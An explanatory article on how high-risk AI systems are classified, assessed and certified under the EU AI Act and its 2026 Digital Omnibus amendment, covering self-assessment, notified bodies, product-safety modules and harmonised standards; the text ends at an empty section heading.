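# Conformity assessment and certification of high-risk AI systems

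## What conformity assessment and certification mean for high-risk AI

Conformity assessment means demonstrating whether a product, process, service, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. Lifts, toys and pacemakers go through it before they reach the European market. Under the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on AI, high-risk AI systems will have to go through it too. These include software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. Before anyone may sell or use such a system in the Union, somebody has to show that it meets legal requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and other matters. The Act also bans a few practices outright, imposes disclosure duties on some systems and leaves most software alone.

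Conformity assessment is primarily the responsibility of the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool is only a deployer, but a bank that builds one for its own staff is also the provider, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use.

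The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but providers of high-risk systems do not yet have to meet its requirements. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

### Who does the assessing

The vocabulary of conformity assessment is much older than the AI Act. The usual reference is ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from two international standards organisations, which classifies assessments by the assessor's relationship to the thing being assessed. In a first-party assessment, the assessor is the person or organisation that provides the thing. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has an interest in using it, typically as a customer. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no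 interest in using the thing.

If a firm builds a tool that helps emergency departments decide which patients to see first, the tests its own engineers run are first-party assessments. A hospital that tries the tool on last year's records before buying it is making a second-party assessment. A testing institute that neither sells nor uses such tools can make a third-party assessment. If the firm hires a consultant to audit the tool on its behalf and under its direction, the audit is still first-party because the firm controls it. Less obviously, ISO/IEC class regulators that protect consumers as second parties, on the ground that they represent users' interests.

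All of these assessors follow roughly the same steps in the same order. They select what to look at, such as a sample of outputs or a set of documents, and establish the facts about it by testing, inspection or audit. Someone then reviews the evidence, decides whether it shows that the requirements are met and, if it does, issues a statement. A provider's statement about its own product is called a declaration, while a written statement by an independent third party that something meets stated requirements is called a certification. The glossary has no word for a customer's statement. According to ISO's *Conformity assessment* page, ISO does not certify anything itself, so an "ISO certificate" is always issued by another body and refers to an ISO standard.

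Such a statement conveys assurance, but according to ISO/IEC it "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". For high-risk AI, any legal effect comes from the AI Act.

### What a certificate is about

A certifier always vouches for a particular object, and the kind of object matters as much as the certifier's independence. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), a page by the now defunct International Accreditation Forum, lists products, processes, systems and persons. Readers who come from AI may misread "systems", which in certification usually means management systems, the documented ways in which an organisation runs some part of its work. The best-known standards for these are ISO 9001, for quality, and ISO 14001, for environmental management. An AI system in the sense of the AI Act is much closer to a product.

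A product certificate is a certifier's assurance that a given product, often in a given version, meets certain criteria. A management-system certificate is an assurance that an organisation has the procedures a standard requires and follows them. A certificate for a person covers that individual's competence, for example as a welder or an auditor.

Suppose a company with forty software products holds an ISO 9001 certificate for "development of human-resources software". The certifier's auditor spent some days at the company, read its procedure for testing software before release, and checked that staff had followed it on a few projects. One of the forty products ranks job applicants. The procedure requires each team to set an accuracy target, test against it and file the result, and the ranking team did all of that. Nobody checked whether the tool puts people who return from parental leave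 below equally qualified rivals, because the procedure doesn't require it. If the auditor had picked this project, its paperwork would have been in order. The company may therefore have properly earned its certificate even though the ranking tool may discriminate.

The certificate has some value, since a company without any release procedure would probably ship worse software. But a buyer who wants to know about the ranking tool needs evidence about the tool itself, and should first check what ISO/IEC call the scope of attestation, the range of objects or characteristics that the statement covers.

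The AI Act also separates requirements on the AI system from requirements on the provider's procedures. Article 3 of the original law, as reproduced in the AI legislation archive AGORA (*EU AI Act*, 2024), defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system fulfils the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2, which apply to the system itself. Article 17, in Section 3, covers the provider's quality management system, meaning its documented procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring its AI systems. A provider must meet both sets of requirements, so good procedures do not make up for a system that fails to meet Section 2.

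### The EU's product-safety model

The AI Act follows the New Legislative Framework, the general pattern for product-safety law that the EU adopted in 2008 and had been working towards since the 1980s. Under this framework, legislators set out essential requirements, which state only in general terms what a product must achieve. For toys, one of these is that small children must not be able to choke on loose parts. The law leaves the size of a dangerous part to a technical standard, under which a part fails if it fits inside a small cylinder modelled on a young child's throat.

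European standards organisations write such standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the requirements covered by the standard are met unless someone shows otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer who chooses another solution has to show that it is good enough. Article 17 of the AI Act accordingly requires a provider who does not apply the relevant standards in full to set out what it does instead.

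The manufacturer then either carries out the assessment alone or, for some products, has to bring in a notified body, which is an assessor designated by a member state. After the assessment, the provider of an AI system signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking to the system, or to its packaging or accompanying documents if the system has no place for it. The provider must keep the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system reaches the market.

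Under Article 3, the CE marking is the provider's own indication that a system conforms, not an official approval. Where the law requires no notified body, the marking can appear on a system that no outsider has examined. Public authorities mostly become involved later, when market surveillance authorities check systems already on the market and can order their correction or withdrawal. By contrast, an authority must authorise each medicine before anybody can sell it.

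It is unclear how well this pattern transfers to AI. A choking hazard is much the same in every nursery, and the cylinder can test for it in seconds. The AI Act is meant to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and there is no comparable test for discrimination. Whether a tool treats job applicants fairly depends on who applies, for which jobs, and how recruiters use its ranking. The pattern can still work if standards writers find tests that most people accept as reasonable proxies, but this is less certain than it was for toys.

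### The requirements themselves

Articles 9 to 15 are the AI Act's counterpart to the essential requirements for a toy or a lift. In AGORA's copy of the Act they run to several pages. Reduced to a sentence each, they are:

- **Article 9, risk management:** throughout the system's life the provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, test the system, and bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level.
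- **Article 10, data:** the data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as complete and free of errors as possible, and the provider must examine them for harmful biases.
- **Article 11, technical documentation:** before the system goes on the market the provider must draw up a file, with contents set by Annex IV, from which authorities and notified bodies can judge whether the system complies.
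- **Article 12, record-keeping:** the system must be able to record events automatically, in logs, for as long as it exists.
- **Article 13, transparency:** deployers must be able to interpret the system's output and use it properly, with the help of instructions that give its purpose, accuracy, limitations and known risks.
- **Article 14, human oversight:** the people in charge of the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
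- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** the system must reach an appropriate level of all three and hold it throughout its life.

These requirements contain no numbers and rely on the words "appropriate", "sufficiently" and "acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so the provider initially makes that judgment. The provider also chooses the metrics and thresholds for the tests, but they must suit the system's purpose and the provider must set them before testing begins.

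Article 8 ties all seven requirements to the system's intended purpose and to the state of the art. An error rate that is tolerable in a tool that suggests training courses may be far too high in one that decides university admissions. Strictly speaking, these articles therefore allow conformity to be assessed only for a system with a particular purpose, not for a model considered apart from any use.

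### How a system becomes high-risk

Whether any of this applies to a given system depends on Article 6. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a short checklist, begins with two preliminary questions, one of which is whether the system meets the Act's definition of AI. The main criterion is inference, meaning that the system works out from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, with some autonomy. Plenty of software falls outside this definition, including some that automates decisions.

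The other preliminary question is the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This gives providers considerable influence over how their own systems are classified, and an incentive to describe a risky product as harmless. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to limit this. Suppose a company's advertisements show recruiters ranking candidates with its general-purpose writing assistant, but its terms of service exclude use in hiring. On the Commission's reading, the system is still high-risk, because the company's overall presentation promotes the excluded use. The Commission also treats a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as good for everything and does not consistently rule out high-risk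 uses.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for issuing them. It published a draft in May, and its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page invited comments until 23 July.

With the purpose settled, a system can become high-risk in two ways.

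Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires a third-party conformity assessment of that product. The listed laws cover medical devices, toys, lifts and radio equipment, among others. The Omnibus has narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The Commission's standard example is an AI application in robot-assisted surgery. Legislators relied on older product laws to determine which products are dangerous enough to need an outside assessor.

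The Omnibus moved machinery into Section B of Annex I, which has included aviation and motor vehicles from the start. Almost none of the AI Act applies directly to products in Section B; the legislation for each sector has to incorporate the Act's requirements instead. The Commission must write matching requirements for AI into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Under Article 6(2), an AI system can qualify as high-risk through a use listed in Annex III, even if no product law is involved. Annex III names particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. The Commission may add uses that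 fall within one of the eight areas and are at least as risky as those already listed, and it may remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk.

### The Article 6(3) exemption

A system that falls under Annex III can still escape. The text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The exemption is open to a system that meets any one of four conditions. In recruitment, plausible cases would be these:

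- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a common format.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a letter that a recruiter has drafted.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as one recruiter's sudden change of habit, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
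- It performs a preparatory task, such as translating applications before a recruiter reads them.

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, so these exemptions cannot apply to it. EU data-protection law defines profiling as automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, such as performance at work. Ranking applicants on their merits is more or less what this definition describes, so the CV-ranking tool from the earlier example cannot be exempt, though the CV-formatting tool probably can.

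The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, give the document to national authorities on request, and register the system in a public EU database. In 2026 the European Union shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register, citing market surveillance and public accountability. A provider who claims the exemption skips conformity assessment altogether, so no assessor reviews the claim. A wrong claim would come to light only if an authority read the register and asked questions, or if someone complained.

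### When the rules apply

The rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months after the original date of 2 August 2026. The rules for Annex I systems apply from 2 August 2028, twelve months after the original date of 2 August 2027. The Omnibus, which postponed both dates, is dated 8 July 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

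The EU gave its official reasons for the delay in the law's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start. Standards, the common specifications that could replace them, and guidance were all late, and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. Providers would have had to comply without knowing in any detail what compliance required, and the EU said that keeping the original date did not justify the cost.

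According to the timeline in the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline for the standards and then an extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Both new compliance dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, providers will have to comply without them unless legislators amend the Act a second time.

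The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. The section on notified bodies has applied since August 2025, and the section on assessment procedures since August 2026. So the procedures exist in law, but no provider is yet required to follow one.

The Act will apply to systems that reach the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union has clarified that the date that counts is when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it in 2029 without any assessment, provided it does not change the design significantly. This exemption may not last long for software that is constantly revised, though much will depend on what authorities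 count as a significant change. For systems that the provider intends public authorities to use, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

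## Which systems the provider may assess itself and which need an outside assessor

In seven of the eight areas of Annex III, the provider assesses its own system without an outside assessor. In the eighth, biometrics, the provider needs a notified body unless it has followed recognised standards in full. For products such as medical devices and lifts, existing product laws determine who carries out the assessment. The rules are in Article 43, which the Omnibus partly rewrote.

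*Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025), a guide for companies, includes among its first questions whether the organisation is the provider. For example, if a toy manufacturer buys an AI safety component from a software firm and sells the toy under its own name, the manufacturer counts as the provider of the AI system and must ensure that the system is assessed.

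A provider can then find its procedure by going through Article 43 in this order:

1. If one of the product laws in Section A of Annex I covers the system, the provider follows the procedure in that law, with some additions from the AI Act. Since the Omnibus, this holds even if the system's use also appears in Annex III.
2. If no such law covers it and the use falls under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, the provider follows the internal control procedure of Annex VI.
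3. If the use falls under point 1 of Annex III, which is biometrics, the provider may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body under Annex VII, but only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must use Annex VII.

Common specifications are a substitute that the Commission can write when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate.

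A tool that helps emergency departments decide which patients to see first would normally go through internal control, because Annex III lists emergency triage. If the tool is also a medical device, it follows the medical-device procedure instead, which for many devices requires a notified body. These assessment routes do not apply to cars, aircraft and now machinery, because they are in Section B of Annex I.

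### Biometric systems

Point 1 of Annex III covers remote biometric identification, emotion recognition, and systems that sort people into categories by their biometric data. It leaves out systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

The Omnibus did not change the rules for biometrics, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, which shows the old and new wording together. A provider loses the choice of procedure if no standards or common specifications exist, if it has applied only part of a standard, or if it has not applied existing common specifications. If the Commission publishes the reference to a standard with a restriction, meaning that it does not accept part of the standard, the provider needs a notified body for that part.

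In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives the example of a system that recognises employees to record their attendance. When AESIA revised the guide in December 2025, no harmonised standards or common specifications for high-risk systems existed, so the provider would have had to use a notified body. Unless the missing standards arrive by December 2027, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need an outside assessor.

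The provider can normally choose its notified body. However, if the police or an immigration or asylum authority will put the system into service, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. For EU institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor fills that role.

The Omnibus made the Commission's AI Office responsible for third-party assessments of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose AI model, and of systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. A notified body still carries out the assessments on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays it directly. AI systems in Annex I products mostly fall outside this rule, so it should mainly affect biometrics.

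### Internal control under Annex VI

Internal control has three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements of Section 2. Then it verifies that its design and development process and its monitoring of the system after sale are consistent with that documentation.

For the tool that ranks job applicants, the first step is for someone at the company to check that the company has a written procedure for each of the thirteen elements listed in Article 17. In the second step, they open the file on the tool and check, requirement by requirement, whether it shows compliance. For example, they check whether it contains a bias test, on suitable data, with a result below the threshold that the team set beforehand. In the third step, they check that the company's practice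 matches the file. If the file describes a test of every new version on applicants who have taken parental leave, they check that the team really runs that test.

Annex VI mentions only examining the documentation, not running new tests. AESIA reads it more broadly and tells providers to use whatever methods each requirement calls for, including trials and tests of the system, and to record what they did. It also advises them to give the work to qualified staff who know the system. Annex VI does not prevent the people who wrote the documentation from also checking it.

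This procedure results in the provider's own declaration of conformity and CE marking, not a certificate. The provider may hire an outside auditor, but the audit has no legal status in the procedure and does not replace any of the three steps.

### Assessment by a notified body under Annex VII

Under Annex VII, the provider makes two applications, one for its quality management system and one for the AI system itself.

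The first application contains a list of the AI systems that the quality management system covers, the technical documentation for each, and documents on every aspect of Article 17. The provider also describes how it keeps its procedures adequate and effective. It declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which should stop providers from applying to several and using the most lenient decision. The notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 and gives its reasons. If the provider later wants to change the approved procedures or add a system to the list, it must tell the notified body, which decides whether a reassessment is necessary.

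The second application contains the technical documentation for the system that the provider wants to sell or put into service. The notified body's powers then increase in stages:

- It reads the documentation. Where relevant and necessary for its task, it gets full access to the data sets for training, validation and testing, if appropriate through a remote connection.
- It may require further evidence or further tests from the provider. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself.
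- It may obtain access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only on a reasoned request, and only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying conformity and found them insufficient. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets continue to apply.

For the attendance system, the provider might submit an error rate from ten thousand photographs that it took in a well-lit lobby. The notified body could notice that few of them show people with dark skin and ask for a new test with a more representative sample and worse light. If the new test were also poor, the notified body would have to run its own. None of this requires the model's parameters, because an assessor can learn a lot about a face-recognition system by feeding it pictures and counting mistakes.

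Access to the parameters could matter more when the assessor is worried about behaviour that ordinary tests are unlikely to trigger. But the assessor would first have to show that it had tried everything else, which is difficult if it doesn't know what to look for. It will be hard to tell whether this threshold is too high until some notified bodies have used the procedure.

The notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate" only if the system itself conforms to Section 2, so a complete file alone is not enough. The certificate identifies the provider and the system and gives the conclusions of the examination and any conditions for its validity.

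If the system does not conform, the notified body refuses the certificate and gives detailed reasons. If the training data are at fault, the refusal must explain what was wrong with them, and the provider must retrain the system before reapplying. For other faults, AESIA says that the provider may appeal, or may reapply after changing the system or the documentation.

After approval, the notified body also carries out periodic audits, in which it checks that the provider still follows its approved procedures and may test the certified systems again. Annex VI does not require such audits.

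### The modules that product laws use

Eleven product laws remain in Section A of Annex I. Nine of them take most of their assessment procedures from a common menu in the European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), part of the New Legislative Framework. The two laws on medical devices have procedures of their own. The menu consists of eight modules:

- Module A, internal production control: the manufacturer documents the design, controls production and declares conformity, all by itself.
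- Module B, type examination: a notified body examines the design, often with a specimen, and certifies the type.
- Module C: the manufacturer makes sure, without outside help, that its products match the type certified under Module B.
- Module D: a notified body approves and audits the manufacturer's quality system for production.
- Module E: a notified body does the same, but only for the inspection and testing of finished products.
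- Module F: a notified body checks the products themselves, either every one or a statistical sample.
- Module G: a notified body examines a single unit, which suits one-off products.
- Module H, full quality assurance: a notified body approves and audits a quality system that covers design, production and testing.

Module B covers only the design, so manufacturers combine it with one of Modules C to F. Some modules have variants, such as Module H1, which adds a design examination to Module H. Annex VII of the AI Act largely mirrors Module H1.

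Many of these conformity assessment procedures concern production. A factory can make a thousand good lifts and then a bad one because a supplier has changed the steel or a machine has gone out of adjustment. Software hardly has this problem, since every copy is the same. An AI system is more likely to go wrong after delivery, when the people or conditions it deals with differ from those in its training data, or when the provider retrains it.

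### What the mapping by Jacobs and colleagues found

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), by Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues at DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, applies these rules to AI in products. It includes a table of every assessment procedure in the AI Act and the Section A laws, set against every product category. For each category, the table shows which procedures a manufacturer may use, which it must combine, and which are alternatives.

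Each of the eight modules was available for some product, but Module H1, the module most similar to Annex VII, appeared only in the laws on lifts and cableways. Many product categories allow procedures, such as Modules B, C, F and G, in which no outsider examines the manufacturer's quality management system. Toy manufacturers that have not followed the harmonised standards for toys use Modules B and C together, and this combination is the only option for the middle category of personal protective equipment.

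Suppose a ride-on toy car brakes automatically when its camera detects an obstacle. Under Modules B and C, a notified body examines one specimen of the car and certifies the type, and the manufacturer handles the remaining steps itself. The notified body may establish that the June version brakes in time, but it learns little about how the company will decide whether a September version with a retrained model is safe to release, or whether anyone at the company reads the accident reports.

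Jacobs and colleagues think this makes such an assessment inconclusive for many AI systems. A system that continues to learn can get worse after the inspection, and a single round of tests may not be enough to predict how a black-box system will behave. In both cases a lot depends on how the company handles surprises, which an assessor can judge only by examining its procedures and coming back to see whether staff follow them. The argument seems right for systems that change often. It is weaker for a model that the manufacturer trains once and never alters, though even that model can encounter conditions it was not trained for. Jacobs and colleagues rely on the wording of the laws rather than a record of failures, which could hardly exist yet.

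The mapping also revealed a problem with classification under Article 6(1), which depends on whether the product law requires a third-party assessment. Most of these laws are older than the AI Act, and lawmakers sorted products into risk classes without considering what risks AI might add. A product that was safe enough not to need a notified body may become more dangerous when software starts making its decisions, but its class often stays the same.

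Custom-made medical devices are the worst case the authors found. The Medical Devices Regulation does not require a notified body to assess them, even in the highest risk class, unless they are implants. One of the authors' examples is custom-made software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment where a mistake could kill the patient. Because no third-party assessment is compulsory, the AI in such a device is not high-risk under Article 6(1). It is therefore exempt from both the outside check and all the requirements in Section 2 of the AI Act, including those on data, logging and human oversight.

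Jacobs and colleagues suspect that legislators did not intend this, and they call for an urgent correction, which the Omnibus did not make. The gap is probably small for now, because a custom-made device is by definition made to a prescription for a single patient. It could grow if AI makes it cheap to tailor medical software to individuals.

### Article 43(3) before and after the Omnibus

Under the original Article 43(3), AI in a Section A product would have gone through the product's own assessment procedure, with the requirements of Section 2 added to the checks. The notified body would also have had the powers in Annex VII to read the documentation, see the data, require or run tests and, as a last resort, examine the model itself. The procedure would have included an assessment of the quality management system only if the product law provided for one.

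In its 2025 Omnibus proposal, the Commission made that assessment compulsory for all these products, but it deleted the sentence that granted the powers over documentation, data and tests. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this replaced the existing weakness with the opposite one. Some products can go through Module H, under which the notified body looks only at the quality system. Under the proposal, the notified body could have approved such a product without testing the AI in it. They argued that the law had to require both kinds of assessment.

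Their article appeared on 17 July 2026, nine days after the date of the final Omnibus and a week before its official publication, so it covers only the proposal. The adopted version of Article 43(3) requires both. It adds an assessment of the quality management system, keeps the powers over documentation, data and tests, and introduces the periodic audits of Annex VII, which neither the original nor a plain Module B and C procedure included. For the toy car, a notified body would now have to examine how the company tests and releases new versions, and return later to check whether it still does so.

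Manufacturers that already have an audited quality system, as many makers of medical devices do, will have less extra work because they can add the elements of Article 17 to that system. Article 43(3) does not make the part of Annex VII on issuing certificates apply, so the notified body presumably records the outcome in whatever certificate the product law provides for.

### When a product can avoid a notified body

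Some product laws, such as those for toys, let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. It was unclear whether AI in such a product would count as high-risk. On a literal reading of Article 6(1), the AI in a toy would not be high-risk if the manufacturer followed the standards, because third-party assessment would not be compulsory.

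Jacobs and colleagues reject that reading. Article 43(3) sets a condition for manufacturers of high-risk products who want to use this option, which would be pointless if using it removed the product from the high-risk category. They conclude that a product should be classified as if its manufacturer had not applied any standards. The recitals of the Omnibus support this conclusion, since they describe products with high-risk AI whose manufacturers continue to rely on standards instead of a notified body.

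The condition is that the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications for all the AI Act's requirements in Section 2. In 2026 the European Union added that high-risk status does not affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure, and that a manufacturer does not have to choose a third-party assessment just because its product contains a high-risk safety component.

These two rules are hard to reconcile. Suppose a manufacturer in late 2028 has followed every toy standard, but the standards for AI are still incomplete. It could assess the toy itself if the toy contained no AI. Because the toy does contain AI, the manufacturer fails the condition and needs a notified body, so in practice the AI does require a third-party assessment. AESIA reached this result in 2025 under the old wording, and the amendment kept the condition. The new rule probably means only that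 high-risk status does not permanently close the standards route. The route remains formally available, and manufacturers can use it once the AI standards exist.

It is also unclear who assesses the quality management system when a manufacturer takes this route. Article 43(3) now requires that assessment for all Section A products, but the parts of Annex VII it refers to are written for cases where a notified body is involved. The manufacturer may have to carry out the assessment alone, as under Annex VI. The Commission could sensibly answer this question in its guidelines on how the AI Act and the product laws fit together, which it has until 1 August 2027 to publish.

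### Machinery

The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, so Article 43 no longer applies to it. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives examples of the AI concerned, such as anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people near a machine. Their manufacturers will in principle need only one assessment, under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Until that regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. According to EUROGIP, legislators wanted to reorganise the obligations rather than abolish them, but the effect will depend on requirements the Commission has yet to write.

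The Machinery Regulation already requires third-party assessment for machinery and safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. A vision system that keeps learning on the factory floor is an obvious example, but the wording may not cover a model that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes.

Where the rule applies, the manufacturer can choose Modules B and C together, Module G, or Module H. Only Module H involves an audit of the quality system. The Commission's new requirements for machinery must reflect Article 17 as well as Section 2, but the Omnibus does not change the list of modules. A machinery manufacturer may therefore have to maintain a quality management system for its AI that no notified body examines. The new Article 43(3) removed this weakness for toys and protective equipment, but it may return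 for industrial robots.

### The dispute over self-assessment

DATUREX's *Recital 125* reproduces the recital in which legislators explained why they relied on self-assessment. They considered third-party assessment important for high-risk AI, but the professionals who certify products before sale had experience in product safety, and the risks of AI were of a different nature. They therefore considered it appropriate to limit third-party assessment outside the product sectors, "at least in an initial phase".

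The argument for self-assessment has some merit. A firm that has inspected lifts for thirty years has no particular skill in judging whether exam-scoring software is fair to dyslexic pupils. The people who built the software at least know how it works and where it tends to fail. A poor outside assessment could also do harm if schools trusted the certificate and stopped checking for themselves.

Assessors are also scarce. According to AESIA, no notified body existed yet under the AI Act in December 2025. Spain had only one for medical devices, where an assessment took six to twelve months on average and had begun to take as long as eighteen. If every provider of recruitment, credit-scoring and exam software needed an outside assessment in 2027, many would face similarly long waits, and the delay and fees would be hardest on small firms. A provider that updates its product every few months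 might need another assessment within a year of receiving its first certificate.

The case against self-assessment starts with how vague the requirements are. A provider that decides for itself whether a risk is "acceptable" or a data set "sufficiently" representative will tend to decide that it is, because it loses money otherwise. This can happen without dishonesty, since engineers who have worked on a system for two years have usually convinced themselves that it is good. Customers may catch some mistakes, but the people who bear the consequences are often job applicants, pupils or asylum seekers, who did not choose the system and may not know it exists.

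Jacobs and colleagues add that internal control is a one-time check. The provider must monitor its system after sale, but no assessor later checks whether it does. They also warn providers not to rely too much on the CE marking, which does not protect them from product liability. The threat of a lawsuit may keep some providers careful, though it works better when someone is injured than when someone is not offered a job interview.

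The treatment of standards is also hard to defend. A provider of biometric systems may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, presumably because self-assessment is more trustworthy when someone else has written the criteria. Yet providers of recruitment software may assess themselves even if no standards exist. The most likely explanation is that there are far more systems in the other seven areas, and notified bodies could not assess them all.

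An outside assessor does not guarantee a sound assessment either. Scholars have criticised the arrangement because notified bodies are mostly private firms, hired and paid by the providers they assess. Outside assessment is therefore better than self-assessment only if somebody supervises the assessors well.

On balance, the shortage of notified bodies is a strong argument for self-assessment in 2027, but it gets weaker as each new body opens. Under Article 43(6), the Commission may move systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III to the Annex VII procedure, or to parts of it, without new legislation. It could, for instance, require an outside check of the test results but no audit of the company. Before moving any systems, it must consider how effective internal control has been and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Effectiveness will be much harder to judge than capacity, because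 the results of internal control stay with the provider unless an authority asks for them.

### Four systems and their routes

The attendance system and the insulin pump in this table are examples from AESIA, updated for the Omnibus.

| System | Why it is high-risk | Procedure | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that ranks job applicants | Annex III, point 4 (employment) | Internal control under Annex VI | None |
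| Biometric system that records employees' attendance | Annex III, point 1 (biometrics) | Annex VII, or Annex VI if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Notified body, unless the provider qualifies for Annex VI and chooses it |
| Smart insulin pump | Annex I, Section A (medical devices) | Procedure of the Medical Devices Regulation, plus the AI Act's requirements, an assessment of the quality management system, and the Annex VII powers over documentation, data and tests | Notified body |
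| Vision system that stops an industrial robot when a person comes near | Annex I, Section B (machinery) | Procedure of the Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements that the Commission must add by August 2028 | Notified body if the system's behaviour is fully or partially self-evolving; otherwise it depends on the type of machine |

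## How legal duties become criteria that can be checked

Whichever procedure applies, someone has to decide whether a system's accuracy is "appropriate" or its training data "sufficiently" representative. Neither word can be measured directly, so someone must first choose what to measure, on which data, and what result counts as a failure. Standards committees made these choices for toys long ago but have finished very little of this work for AI, so providers and assessors still have to make most of the choices themselves.

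### From a request to a presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard begins with a request in which the Commission specifies the legal requirements to cover. The Commission sent its request for the AI Act to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the Act was final. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Experts from industry, universities and civil society join the committee through their national bodies.

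The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards lists ten areas covered by the standardisation request. Eight match requirements for the system itself: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The other two are quality management and conformity assessment. Technical documentation is not listed, perhaps because Annex IV already specifies what it must contain.

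Once JTC 21 has a draft, the national bodies circulate it for comment in a stage called the Enquiry. A Formal Vote on the revised text normally follows. In October 2025, after the April and August deadlines had passed, CEN and CENELEC confirmed that they would skip this vote for AI standards that got a positive result in the Enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measure as exceptional and temporary. The drawback is that JTC 21 then deals with comments from the Enquiry only in the next version. If a disability organisation points out that a test ignores people who use screen readers, the first version, which providers will have in December 2027, may still contain that gap.

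The Commission reviews the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity applies only once that reference is published, since publishing the standard alone has no legal effect. An annex to each referenced standard shows which clause corresponds to which legal requirement.

The presumption moves the burden of proof, and whoever carries that burden may well lose when a requirement is as vague as "sufficiently representative". Suppose an inspector from a market surveillance authority suspects that the data behind an exam-scoring tool under-represent pupils who learned the language late. If the provider followed a referenced standard on data, the inspector has to show that the data fall short of Article 10; otherwise, the provider has to show that they meet it.

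So far one standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management systems, has completed the whole process. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) confirmed its publication on 30 July. The Official Journal reference followed on 14 October, through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. BSI, the British national standards body, had prematurely promised a presumption of conformity on 23 July, almost three months before that reference, in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026).

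EN 18286 concerns the provider's procedures under Article 17, so following it does not create a presumption that any system is accurate or fair. It also does not let the provider of a biometric system choose internal control, because that option depends on standards for the system requirements in Section 2. In its revised request of 2025, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17, so the exact effect of the October reference may be open to argument.

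### The standards still in draft

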